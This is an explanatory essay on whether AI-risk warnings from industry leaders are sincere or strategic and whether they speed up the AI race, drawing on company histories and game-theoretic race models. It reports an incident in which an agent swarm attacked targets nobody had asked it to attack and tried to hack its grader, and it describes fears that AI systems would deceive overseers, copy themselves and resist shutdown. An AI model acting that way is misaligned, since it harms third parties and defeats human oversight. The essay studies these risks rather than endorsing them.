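# Warnings about AI risk and the race to build AI: how they reinforce each other, and how to tell sincere warnings from strategic ones

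## What the dispute is about

Warnings about AI risk are public statements that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe, up to human extinction. Many come from people who run, fund or work for the companies building AI fastest. This is odd for an industry, and observers disagree about whether these people are sincere and whether their warnings slow AI development or speed it up.

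On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the best-known warning, a one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. It says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The listed signatories include Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists whose research made today's systems possible, also signed. The organisers wanted to make such fears easier to voice and to show the experts who held them how many others did too. No leader of Meta had signed, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The statement contains no estimate of the risk, no account of how extinction would come about, and no commitments, such as a promise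 to build more slowly.

The signatories' companies kept building AI and sped up. In June 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both published papers calling for a global slowdown. Within the same fortnight, both released new flagship models and filed to sell shares to the public, as Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*. In September Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems had begun to help build their successors. In November Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq with a prospectus that warns of "existential risks to humanity". It raised $81.3 billion, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026).

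*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a paper on coordination failures, treats it as a puzzle that warnings from leading researchers do not slow AI development. The warnings may even help speed it up.

### The companies, the danger and the proposed brakes

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are frontier companies, meaning they train the most capable AI models. OpenAI makes ChatGPT. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, makes Gemini. Anthropic, which Amodei founded with other former OpenAI employees, makes Claude. To train a model, engineers run enormous amounts of data through a network of numbers, and a program adjusts the numbers until the output scores well on a chosen measure. This takes so many specialised chips that every frontier company depends on funding from investors or a rich parent company, and these funders expect a return.

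The fear of losing control comes from how AI models are trained. Engineers reward results rather than writing a model's aims line by line, and the model can learn to produce those results in ways nobody wanted. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, define the "control problem" as the difficulty of getting an AI system to do what people want, which arises partly because nobody can specify a wish fully enough to rule out every misreading. A misreading by a weak system is a nuisance, but researchers fear that a system able to plan and act by itself might deceive its overseers, copy itself and resist attempts to shut it down, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. The worst case Axios lists is recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI faster than people can follow.

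Amodei's main evidence is a 2026 incident involving OpenAI's systems and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves) attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack into the program that graded their performance. The damage was minimal, but Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet. The incident is good evidence that current systems sometimes pursue a goal in ways their makers did not intend. The claim that such behavior could lead to human extinction is a forecast, and some informed people reject it. Bristow and colleagues wrote in 2024 that researchers who work on AI's present harms, such as biased hiring or policing decisions, mostly thought the chance of uncontrollable AI in the foreseeable future was negligible.

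Proposals to hold AI back vary widely in how much they would stop. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, published an open letter that called on all laboratories to take at least a six-month pause from training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The letter gathered over 30,000 signatures, but no pause followed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes halting the race altogether, which it says would require every relevant company and government to take part.

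Amodei wants a milder measure he calls pacing, which would slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can catch up, while training continues. Outside evaluators would work inside each company and check its conduct. Companies in democratic countries would agree on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult, and democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. In a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". A chief executive's call to slow AI down can therefore still allow for rapid progress, and Amodei writes that under his plan progress "will still seem fast".

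### Two readings of the warnings

Some critics consider the warnings sales talk. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour argues that when insiders say their products could wipe out humanity, they mean that their work is supremely important and demands unprecedented investment. He adds that the extinction story distracts from the damage AI already does. Other critics suspect that the warnings are a bid for favourable rules, since a government convinced that AI is so dangerous might trust only a few large companies with it.

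The opposite view is that the speakers mean what they say. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, reviews the cynical explanations and calls all of them "clearly false". He argues that experts with no company ties are just as worried, and that the warnings would be an incredibly stupid corporate plot. He also points out that Amodei was debating the danger of superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he had no job in the technology industry.

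On this second reading, the warnings should cause Anthropic commercial trouble, and they sometimes have, though no more than it could easily withstand. In August 2026 the technology investor Gavin Baker complained publicly that Amodei's warnings were making Americans more hostile to AI and to new data centres. In October Mark Levine, New York City's comptroller, who oversees the city's public pension funds, wrote to Amodei asking Anthropic to suspend its share sale. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic拿出3208亿，这是为AI灭世论"买单"吗？* (2026), Levine listed the company's recent warnings in his letter and argued that a company that wants AI to slow down should be just as cautious about going public. But Levine's funds had only about $7 million in Anthropic, held indirectly, out of more than $325 billion. The sale went ahead the next month, and the shares closed their first day 17% above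 the offer price.

In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026), a professor of communication, sides with neither camp. He accepts that the risks may be real but holds that talk of doom helps to sell AI, "intentional or not". He can consistently hold both views only because the two camps are partly answering different questions.

### Believed, true, accelerating

People who argue about AI warnings often shift between asking whether the speaker believes the warning, whether it is true, and whether it causes acceleration. Acceleration here means more money, staff, computing power or political support for building more capable AI sooner. Answering one of these questions does very little to answer the others.

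People can be sincere about AI risk and still be badly wrong. Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on deep learning, the technique behind current AI. Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn the public, and puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% or more. Bengio turned to activism in the same year. Alexander notes that LeCun, however, says he isn't worried.

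A sincere warning can also accelerate AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, became one of the field's best-known pessimists. He also helped to connect DeepMind with the investor Peter Thiel, as Hagey (2025) recounts in *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*. (Yudkowsky had started out wanting to hasten superhuman AI, so not everything he set in motion counts as the effect of a warning.)

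A strategic warning can also be true, since a company can profit from warning about a real danger. The day after the 2023 statement came out, Griffin (2023), in *The real reason companies are warning*, likened it to a "reverse marketing campaign" for products so powerful that they could end the world, but he also called the danger "very real indeed".

*Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, a June 2023 editorial in *Nature*, shows how the questions get mixed up. It objected that the spectre of all-powerful AI fuels competition between nations, encourages investment in technology firms and weakens the arguments for regulating them. These claims are about the effects of doomsday talk, and they could all be true even if doomsday were likely. Price and Connelly's reply, *Nature and the Machines* (2023), opens by asking whether AI does pose existential risks to humanity,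 which the objection does not address.

### Sincere, strategic and motivated

A sincere warning is one that the speaker believes and would still give if it brought no advantage. A strategic warning is one given for the advantage it brings, whether or not the speaker believes it. An executive who fears that AI could cause human extinction, but who would keep quiet if silence brought more advantage, is therefore giving a strategic warning.

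Sincerity is hard to observe because it depends on what a speaker would do in circumstances that may never arise. Outsiders have to look for the closest circumstances that did arise. Amodei's 2013 remarks come close, since he had no AI company to promote at the time, and they are strong evidence that he sincerely holds the general fear about AI. They are much weaker evidence about his 2026 opinions on who should build AI, how fast and under which rules, because he formed those while running a company with a large stake in the answers.

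Motivated beliefs fall in that gap. A person holds them honestly, and would pass a lie detector, but the person's interests have shaped them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes roughly this complaint about Amodei. He thinks Amodei has a conscience and believes what he writes, but that the concern "takes a back seat" to commercial ambition. He argues that Amodei was not worried enough to delay going public, and that the proposals in the pacing plan all benefit Anthropic.

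If company leaders hold motivated beliefs, the most likely one is the safer-builder argument, the claim that since someone will build dangerous AI, it is better that careful people build it first. Amodei defends a related view. He holds that Anthropic can lower the total risk by setting an example, that the example influences competitors more when Anthropic leads the market, and that letting authoritarian states build AI first is unacceptable. He rejects the claim that Anthropic should rush to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, and he admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". The argument may well be right, but it is exactly what the head of a leading AI company would most like to be true, and such a person is badly placed to notice a flaw in it. Reassuring beliefs deserve the same suspicion. LeCun, for example, runs an AI company worth $3 billion, and it suits him if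 AI is harmless.

Most people who warn about AI risk have mixed motives, and at Anthropic this is partly by design. Amodei's strategy is to make safety good for business. He writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, so that those companies will copy it. When this strategy works, a practice that Anthropic adopted out of conviction also attracts staff, and sometimes customers and good press. Outsiders learn most about a company's motives when its convictions conflict with its profits, and the strategy makes such conflicts rarer when it succeeds.

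People within the same company can also issue the same warning for different reasons. A researcher may be frightened, a lawyer may be drafting a prospectus, and a chief executive may be courting legislators. Bristow and colleagues observe that even well-meaning academics and campaigners may unintentionally promote corporate interests when they talk about existential risk.

### How warnings might feed the race

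The claim that warnings accelerate AI describes a loop:

> warning → attention, money, rules or new entrants → faster development → more warnings

Warnings about AI risk can speed up AI development even if everyone involved is sincere. A warning makes people notice AI. Some of them invest in it, some write rules that happen to suit the largest firms, and some start their own laboratories because they trust nobody else to be careful. Development speeds up, which gives people more to be alarmed about and leads to the next warning.

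The evidence is stronger for some links than for others. Attention is easy to document. The post in which the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 drew over 110 million views. The evidence for the last link, from speed back to alarm, is direct testimony. Amodei gives two reasons for calling for a slower pace, the recent acceleration and the swarm incident.

The link from attention to money is the doubtful one. *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (Peck, 2026) quotes Mandeep Singh, a research head at Bloomberg Intelligence, as saying that existential risk, if anything, helps the companies, because firms and governments would have to buy AI to defend themselves against AI. But Singh also says investors are looking mainly at revenue and how fast it has grown. Much of the money might therefore have come even without warnings about extinction.

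Warnings can also slow AI development. The investor Paul Kedrosky told Peck that some of his fellow investors believe talk of doom could backfire by prompting the White House to take a stake in the company, diluting shareholders' investments. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligence. The same warning can both attract capital and prompt a hostile bill. Whether the loop speeds up AI on balance depends on the relative size of those effects, and on how fast the companies would have grown if their leaders hadn't voiced their fears.

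## How fear of AI brings founders, money and methods to AI companies

Fear of AI might speed up AI development in several ways, and the founding of new companies is the easiest to trace because the founders explained why they started them. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all had founders who said that AI could destroy humanity, and some of their first investors and staff agreed. Émile Torres, a philosopher who studies human extinction, argues in Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* that no group has done more to accelerate the race than the people who fear its outcome.

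### The safer-builder argument

Torres's explanation is that many of these people accept the safer-builder argument. Spelled out, it runs as follows:

1. AI far more capable than today's could cause a catastrophe.
2. Someone will build it, whatever any one group decides.
3. The danger depends on how careful the builder is.
4. We would be more careful than whoever would otherwise build it.
5. Only a company at the frontier can decide how to build the most capable systems, or influence the others that do.
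6. So we should start a company and keep it at the frontier.

The conclusion could be wrong even if all the premises are true, because the argument leaves out a harm of adding a competitor. A new competitor makes existing companies hurry, and companies take less care when they hurry.

Some simple arithmetic shows when the benefit outweighs that cost. Let *r* be the risk of catastrophe if a rival wins the race, *m* the risk if the newcomer wins, *q* the newcomer's chance of winning, and *d* the risk that a faster race adds whoever wins. If the newcomer stays out, the risk is *r*. If it enters, the risk is *qm* + (1 − *q*)*r* + *d*. Entry therefore reduces the risk only if

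> *q*(*r* − *m*) > *d*

Suppose that *r* is 20%, *q* is 0.3 and *d* is 2 percentage points. A founder who believes that *m* is 5% expects entry to remove 0.3 × 15 = 4.5 points of risk and add 2, so the total risk falls from 20% to 17.5%, and the founder enters. If *m* is really 15%, entry removes only 1.5 points and the total risk rises to 20.5%. The break-even value of *m* is about 13.3%, so a company with an *m* between 13.3% and 20% is safer than its rivals but still raises the total risk by joining them.

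Nobody can measure *m* in advance, so would-be founders have to guess how careful they will be under pressures they have not yet felt. If the true figure is 15% for five of them, and they guess 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% and 25%, their guesses are right on average. But only the two with the lowest guesses start companies, and those two guesses average 7.5%, half the true risk. This resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize's value. All five can be sincere, and the industry will still fill up with founders who trust themselves, because those who doubt themselves stay out.

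This condition omits the good that Amodei hopes Anthropic's example will do. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a company spokesperson who calls this "a race to the top on safety". If a newcomer's example lowers the risk from its rivals by *s* points, entry helps when *q*(*r* − *m*) + (1 − *q*)*s* > *d*. When *m* is 15%, a single point of *s* is enough to make entry helpful, because it adds 0.7 to the left side, raising it from 1.5 to 2.2. Small differences in *s* and *d* can therefore determine whether a safety-minded company helps, and nobody has good estimates of either.

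### Three companies, each founded in distrust

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do practically any cognitive task a human can. They had no leading company to distrust at the time, but Legg feared the technology itself. In 2011 he called it his "number 1 risk for this century" on LessWrong, a forum Yudkowsky had created. At the end of that year he forecast human-level AI for around 2028, so he had reason to think someone would build it soon.

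According to a 2023 profile in TIME, Legg also raised the risks with people who applied for jobs at DeepMind, to see how they would react. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, said that her conversations with him made her worry about her children's future. Raising the risks in interviews is decent evidence that Legg was sincere, since it could have scared off good candidates. It may also have helped DeepMind find people who thought the work was very important.

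*Book Review: The Infinity Machine*, an essay on Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, recounts that Legg brought Hassabis to the Singularity Summit to look for money. Yudkowsky and Thiel had co-founded the Summit, a conference on the promise and dangers of AGI, with the engineer Ray Kurzweil. Through the conference, Yudkowsky introduced Legg and Hassabis to Thiel, who invested $1.85 million in DeepMind.

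Google bought DeepMind in 2014, after Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and an early DeepMind investor, had tried to buy it himself. A LessWrong *Book review* of this history says that Hassabis chose Google mainly because it could credibly promise enough computing power, and that Musk then turned against him. In 2015 Musk and Altman started OpenAI as a non-profit so that Google would not control AGI alone. They voiced the same fear in private emails that a lawsuit later made public. Altman wrote that year that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He later credited Yudkowsky with a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. He was partly teasing a critic, so this is weak evidence by itself, but it fits the rest of the history.

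Musk's case also shows how hard it is to separate fear from rivalry. He was worried about Google, but he had also lost a deal to it. He signed the 2023 pause letter and announced another AI company, xAI, four months later.

Seven employees, led by Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, left OpenAI to start Anthropic in 2021. Former employees told Nolan that the group left mainly because they felt OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some added that personal conflicts between Altman and Dario Amodei played a part. The founders were also in a hurry because they expected the cost of training a leading model to keep rising, which meant a group that waited might never catch up.

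In 2015, OpenAI's founders saw it as the careful newcomer in this arithmetic, with a low *m*, but by 2021 some of its senior staff saw it as the careless rival, with a high *r*. Both judgments may have been right at the time, because companies change. But the relevant *m* depends on how careful the company is when it wins the race, possibly decades after its founding, and a founder's good intentions are poor evidence of that. Anthropic now faces the same suspicion. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider it "the most likely company to get everyone killed".

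### Investors who wanted to displace careless money

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who made a fortune from Skype, was one of the first rich technologists to take the fear of AI seriously. A four-hour conversation with Yudkowsky in 2009 helped convince him. He then invested more than $100 million in more than 100 start-ups, including DeepMind and Anthropic, hoping to steer AI towards safety. "I want to displace money that doesn't care," he said in Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* (2023).

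This strategy makes sense only if the companies would have found the money anyway. In that case, Tallinn's investment doesn't speed up AI development, and it gives him some influence and profits that he can spend on safety research. If the companies would have struggled without him, his money helped create competitors in a race he wanted to slow down. Tallinn has since argued that Anthropic's founders would have raised just as much elsewhere, perhaps on better terms. He is probably right, given how easily other former OpenAI employees raised money, though this argument also makes his own investment look harmless.

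In 2021 Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round, of $124 million. He told Semafor that at the time he was glad to see a company focused on safety but also aware that "this is proliferation". Instead of taking a board seat himself, he argued for giving it to Luke Muehlhauser, a safety researcher who shared his worries. Anthropic also listed as investors Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who gives heavily to work on AI risk, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google.

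Other people considered the same things and chose not to invest. Wei Dai, a long-time writer on AI risk, turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic. He didn't want to signal approval of its plans, and he worried that owning a stake would bias what he thought and said about the company.

By April 2023 Tallinn thought his strategy had failed. The companies he had funded would not sign the pause letter, and he believed they were advancing too quickly for even conscientious ones to keep AI under control. He still considered Anthropic far more careful than its competitors, but he was "not sure if anyone should be" doing the work. In a 2026 interview on the podcast Manifold, he was still warning that AI might come to sustain itself without humans. He also sits on the board of the Center for AI Safety, according to SCAI's *Jaan TALLINN*, a biography from a Singapore conference. The center published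 the 2023 extinction statement, so Tallinn has supported both the best-known warning and two of the companies whose leaders signed it.

Investors worried about AI risk mattered most at the start. Whatever influence they hoped to buy soon shrank as ordinary investors put in far more money. Sam Bankman-Fried, then the head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and a prominent donor to AI safety, led Anthropic's second round, when the company had about 40 staff. Google invested $300 million soon afterwards, and Amazon invested billions. Anthropic's share sale raised more than 600 times as much as Tallinn's round.

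### Staff with a conscience

Fear of AI also brought AI companies some skilled researchers, who were scarcer than money. Most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, as Nolan reports, and many belonged to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to try to do the most good. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation close to that movement, advertised Anthropic jobs, mostly safety-related, to its readers.

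A safety mission helps recruit people who might otherwise refuse to work on AI. A commentator quoted by White in *Activity tagged "Anthropic"* argues that it also helped Anthropic hire many people away from OpenAI. In this commentator's view, Anthropic lets researchers build "a machine god" while thinking of themselves as people who care about the dangers. This appeal doesn't require any dishonesty, because someone who is both frightened of AI and fascinated by it will prefer an employer that takes both feelings seriously.

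How much these recruits speed up AI depends on what they would have done otherwise. A researcher who moves from OpenAI to Anthropic adds little to the total effort, although a second strong company may make the first work faster. One who would otherwise have stayed at a university adds more. People who defend taking these jobs argue that if everyone worried about AI refused them, the companies would carry on only slightly slower, with staff who cared less about the risks. That is a reasonable argument for an individual safety researcher taking a job, but a weaker one for founding a company, because a new company can add a competitor.

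The influence of such recruits can also fade. Anthropic has grown to more than 5,000 people, and former employees told Nolan that it has at times struggled to keep its original culture.

### How a safety method became part of a product

Researchers worried about AI also developed training from human feedback, which helped turn language models into products. A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. This makes it fluent, but it may continue a question with more questions instead of answering it. In training from human feedback, people choose which of the model's answers they prefer, and engineers train a second model to predict those choices. They then adjust the first model until its answers score well with the second.

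Safety researchers were interested in human evaluation because people can often recognise what they want even when they can't specify it. Paul Christiano, who led much of the early work at OpenAI, regarded it as the simplest plausible way to make AI do what people want. In 2017 Christiano, Amodei and colleagues used it to teach a simulated figure to do backflips. Amodei then wanted a language model that could hold a meaningful conversation about human values, he told the journalist Karen Hao in 2019. OpenAI's first such model, GPT-1, was too weak, so his safety team had a reason to help build bigger models before its research had produced anything to sell.

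Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, defends research on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). He argues that researchers can't make much progress on harder safety problems until they have tried the basic solutions and seen how those fail. He also thinks companies would have adopted RLHF, or something like it, once it became commercially important. He guesses that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 put him among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI, but not the top ten. He estimates that he sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent over that period and brought powerful AI perhaps a few days closer.

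Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disputed this in the comments. He argued that human feedback was the only substantial difference between GPT-3, a 2020 model that few members of the public used, and ChatGPT, which reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months of its launch in late 2022. He estimated that ChatGPT's success brought roughly $10 billion of extra investment into AI, and blamed it for an arms race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded more because it had a free and convenient chat window, the underlying model had improved, and the public had missed earlier progress. He thought that training the model to imitate good example conversations would have worked about as well as human feedback.

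OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate answers that human reviewers had rated highly, and trained its successor, text-davinci-003, with the full method. Christiano had seen comparisons in which the successor was only modestly better. These comparisons support his side of the argument, but OpenAI may have changed other things between the models. Also, because both models learned from human ratings, the comparisons test only the last part of the method.

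Habryka's best evidence was Sydney, the chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in early 2023. Its hostility alarmed users. Outsiders guessed that Microsoft had skipped the reinforcement step, and Habryka concluded that a chatbot without that step was not commercially viable. Others thought Microsoft had trained Sydney badly, because it had faults that earlier models without the step did not. On this evidence, human feedback probably improves a typical answer less than it helps a company prevent embarrassing ones, which is still valuable to a large company with a reputation to protect.

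### The charge of moderate acceleration

Christiano thinks a better argument against safety-minded researchers is that they helped to train large language models in the first place. Critics within the safety movement have made this argument against Amodei and his colleagues, calling them "moderate accelerationists". These critics accept that the group had real concerns about safety, but object that it twice chose to speed AI up, first by scaling up OpenAI's models and then by founding a competitor.

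Amodei co-led the team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3. GPT-3 had 175 billion adjustable numbers, ten times as many as any comparable earlier model. According to Hao, some colleagues wanted to grow the models gradually, but Amodei insisted on using all ten thousand chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer at once. Using a version of the safer-builder argument, he reasoned that OpenAI should scale up as fast as possible but delay release, to give itself time to make the model safe before less careful competitors caught up.

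The plan depended on restraint that Amodei could not enforce. OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in 2020. His own team had also given away part of the lead that January by publishing "scaling laws", formulas that relate a model's performance to its size, its data and the computing power used in training. Competitors learned from them that spending more would predictably bring better results.

The researchers' defenders reply that others would have built the same systems slightly later and with less care. Google engineers had invented the transformer, the network design behind all these models, and Alec Radford, who led the first GPT project, had no particular connection to safety work. Defenders add that a delay might have made later progress more abrupt. Chips keep improving, so a company that started late could have scaled up much faster, leaving society less time to adapt. The critics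 answer that early demand for AI also led manufacturers to make more and better chips, so a late starter would have had less hardware to scale up with.

The most useful evidence on who is right is what other companies did after GPT-3. Hao reports that researchers at Google and Meta asked for the resources to build similar models and that their executives refused. Chinese companies treated such models as a sideline. None of these companies committed fully until after ChatGPT, which suggests that OpenAI brought the boom forward considerably. On the other hand, DeepMind moved resources into language models after GPT-3, and Google had a capable conversational model, LaMDA, by early 2022. Google could therefore have launched something like ChatGPT without a technical breakthrough if its executives had changed their minds, but nobody knows how long that would have taken.

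Guesses about the size of the speed-up look wildly inconsistent until one asks what each of them imagines away:

| What is imagined away | Who is guessing | Estimated speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's work at OpenAI, 2017–2020 | Christiano | A few days |
| The release of ChatGPT | Christiano | 1–4 weeks |
| The release of ChatGPT | Habryka | 8–16 weeks |
| OpenAI as a whole | Critics of "moderate accelerationists" | At least a few years |

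The gap between the last row and the others is smaller than it looks. The last row is about the time until a product like ChatGPT, while the others are about the time until far more powerful AI, and an early product does not bring everything after it forward by the same amount. Torres goes further than any of these guesses and finds it plausible that there would be no race yet without the people who fear AI. But Torres's evidence is mostly a list of personal connections, which shows that these people took part but not what others would have done in their place.

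Even if people agreed on how many weeks were lost, they could still disagree about whether entry was worthwhile, because *d* measures added risk, not lost time. Christiano expects most effective safety work to happen when researchers can study systems close to the dangerous ones, so he thinks time lost in 2018 mattered little. Someone who believes safety requires a theoretical breakthrough or a treaty would regret losing the same weeks much more.

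## Why companies that fear the outcome keep racing

Fear can explain why founders joined the race, but it doesn't obviously explain why their companies kept going at full speed. Many critics take this as proof that the warnings are insincere, which follows only if stopping would make a catastrophe less likely. If rivals would build the same system a few months later, a company that stops gives up profits and influence and may reduce the risk very little. Two mathematical models of the race help to show when stopping would make so little difference, and how much a company's decision to race reveals about what it believes.

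### A race in which everyone knows the danger

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is set at random between 0 and a maximum of µ. Each team then chooses a level of precaution, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its level of precaution, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's level of precaution is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI fails, every team suffers the disaster, including careful teams that lost.

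The teams do want to avoid disaster. Each values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't mind who wins when *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, their own included. All *n* teams then choose the same level of precaution, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that trims its precautions by a tiny amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by µ. Winning instead of losing is worth *e* times the level of precaution, because the prize exists only if the AI works. Against this, the team makes a disaster slightly likelier in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. Teams keep trimming until the gain and the cost balance, which happens when

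> precaution = µ / (*e* × *n*)

or at complete precaution if that comes to more than 1. With µ and *e* both at 1, two teams settle on 0.5 and face a 50% chance of disaster. Five teams settle on 0.2 and face an 80% chance.

The teams in this race are honest and well informed about the risk. Each could announce the exact odds of disaster and still keep cutting precautions, because the main effect of staying careful alone would be to help a less careful team win.

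Knowledge usually makes things worse. If teams know their own capability but not their rivals', the weaker ones take bigger risks to make up for it. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the strongest team always wins, but it takes enough risk to stop the runner-up from overtaking it, so a close race is the most dangerous kind. Setting µ to 2 in the formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive gives these chances of disaster:

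| Teams | Enmity (*e*) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0% | 3% | 12% |

The bottom row partly supports the critics. Enmity is the ratio of what a team loses when a rival succeeds to what it loses in a disaster, so a team that thinks extinction is ten times worse than defeat has an *e* of 0.1. Five such teams run much smaller risks than five teams with high enmity. A company that dreads extinction far more than defeat should therefore take strong precautions even during a race, and if it cuts them, that is some evidence that it cares more about winning than this.

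It doesn't reveal whether those priorities are selfish, though. Someone may believe a particular rival's success would be close to a disaster. Musk and Altman felt something like this about Google in 2015, and Amodei feels it about authoritarian states. An executive who simply hates losing also has a high *e* and would behave the same way.

### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

Teams in the 2013 model choose once and can't react to each other, but real companies watch their rivals for years and can speed up or slow down at any time. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model this in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* and ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government making them.

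In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each of two firms chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the sum of its progress so far. A safety threshold, which represents safety research and society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once it goes above, a disaster can strike at any moment, at a rate called the hazard, and would end both firms' profits permanently. Until then, a firm's own progress makes its profits grow at a rate α, and its rival's progress makes them shrink at a smaller rate β.

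Consider two firms that are level with each other and with the threshold, and suppose the hazard above it is a constant, λ. If both race, each firm's profits grow at α − β. Call the rate at which investors discount future profits ρ. Allowing for the chance that a disaster ends everything, each firm is worth

> 1 / (ρ + λ − (α − β))

times its current annual profits. If both pace, they advance at speed *g*, stay on the threshold and run no risk. Their profits grow at only *g*(α − β), so each is worth

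> 1 / (ρ − *g*(α − β))

The second figure is higher when

> λ > (1 − *g*)(α − β)

The left-hand side is the risk that firms avoid by pacing, and the right-hand side is the growth they give up. If *g* = 0.5 and α − β = 0.2, with time measured in years, profits grow by about 20% a year under racing and about 10% under pacing. Pacing is therefore worth more once the hazard exceeds 0.1, or roughly a 10% chance of disaster each year. With a discount rate of 0.3, a firm that paces is worth 5 times its annual profits. A firm that races is worth 6.7 times its annual profits at a hazard of 0.05, 5 times at 0.1 and 4 times at 0.15.

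When the hazard is below the cutoff of 0.1, the firms can't sustain a permanent slowdown, because each would do better by racing, whatever the other did. At a hazard of 0.09, the firms have an even chance of a disaster within eight years, yet two profit-maximising firms would still race. They ignore everyone else's losses, and Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that counted those losses would find pacing easier to sustain.

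The cutoff also rises with the rewards of racing. AI companies' revenues have grown much faster than 20% a year. If racing nearly tripled profits every year, the cutoff under the same formula would be a hazard of 0.5, or a 39% annual chance of disaster. That figure is too high because such growth can't last, but purely commercial firms will still tolerate more danger as AI becomes more lucrative.

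### Why both may race when both would rather slow down

Above the cutoff, both firms would earn more by pacing together than by racing, but they may race anyway. If two firms are level and only one slows down, the other still pushes the frontier forward at full speed, so the slower firm faces the same risk of disaster and earns lower profits.

A firm that is slightly ahead has more to gain from slowing, because its progress sets the frontier until its rival catches up. But if the rival then keeps racing, the leader has given up its lead for only a short period of safety. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case in which a firm with a small lead earns 0.3448 on their scale if it races at once and 0.3396 if it first lets its rival catch up. That difference of about 1.5% is enough to keep a profit-maximising firm racing.

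Slowing alone also costs more growth than slowing together. When both firms hold back, each loses the α from its own progress but is spared the β that its rival's progress would have cost it. A firm that holds back alone loses the full α. Racing therefore stops being an equilibrium (a situation in which neither firm gains by changing its strategy alone) only when the hazard exceeds (1 − *g*)α. If α is 0.5 and β is 0.3, the three regions are:

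| Hazard | What the firms can settle into |
|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | Only racing |
| 0.1 to 0.25 | Racing or pacing |
| Above 0.25 | Only pacing |

In the middle region, a firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do, so the common comparison with the prisoner's dilemma is slightly misleading. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), for example, describes AI companies as agreeing on the danger while each would lose too much by slowing down alone. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting even when sure that the other will cooperate. A firm in the middle region, however, does better by pacing if it is sure that its rival will pace. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Talking can help in such a game because doubt about each other keeps the firms from pacing.

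In the model, a pause also has to be short, because existing systems go on creating risk during it and a long wait is unprofitable. With a hazard of 0.15 and the other numbers above, two evenly matched firms would pause only if safety could catch up within about a year. If their systems were further ahead of safety than that, they would keep racing. Pacing can work across a larger gap if safety research is faster or investors are more patient.

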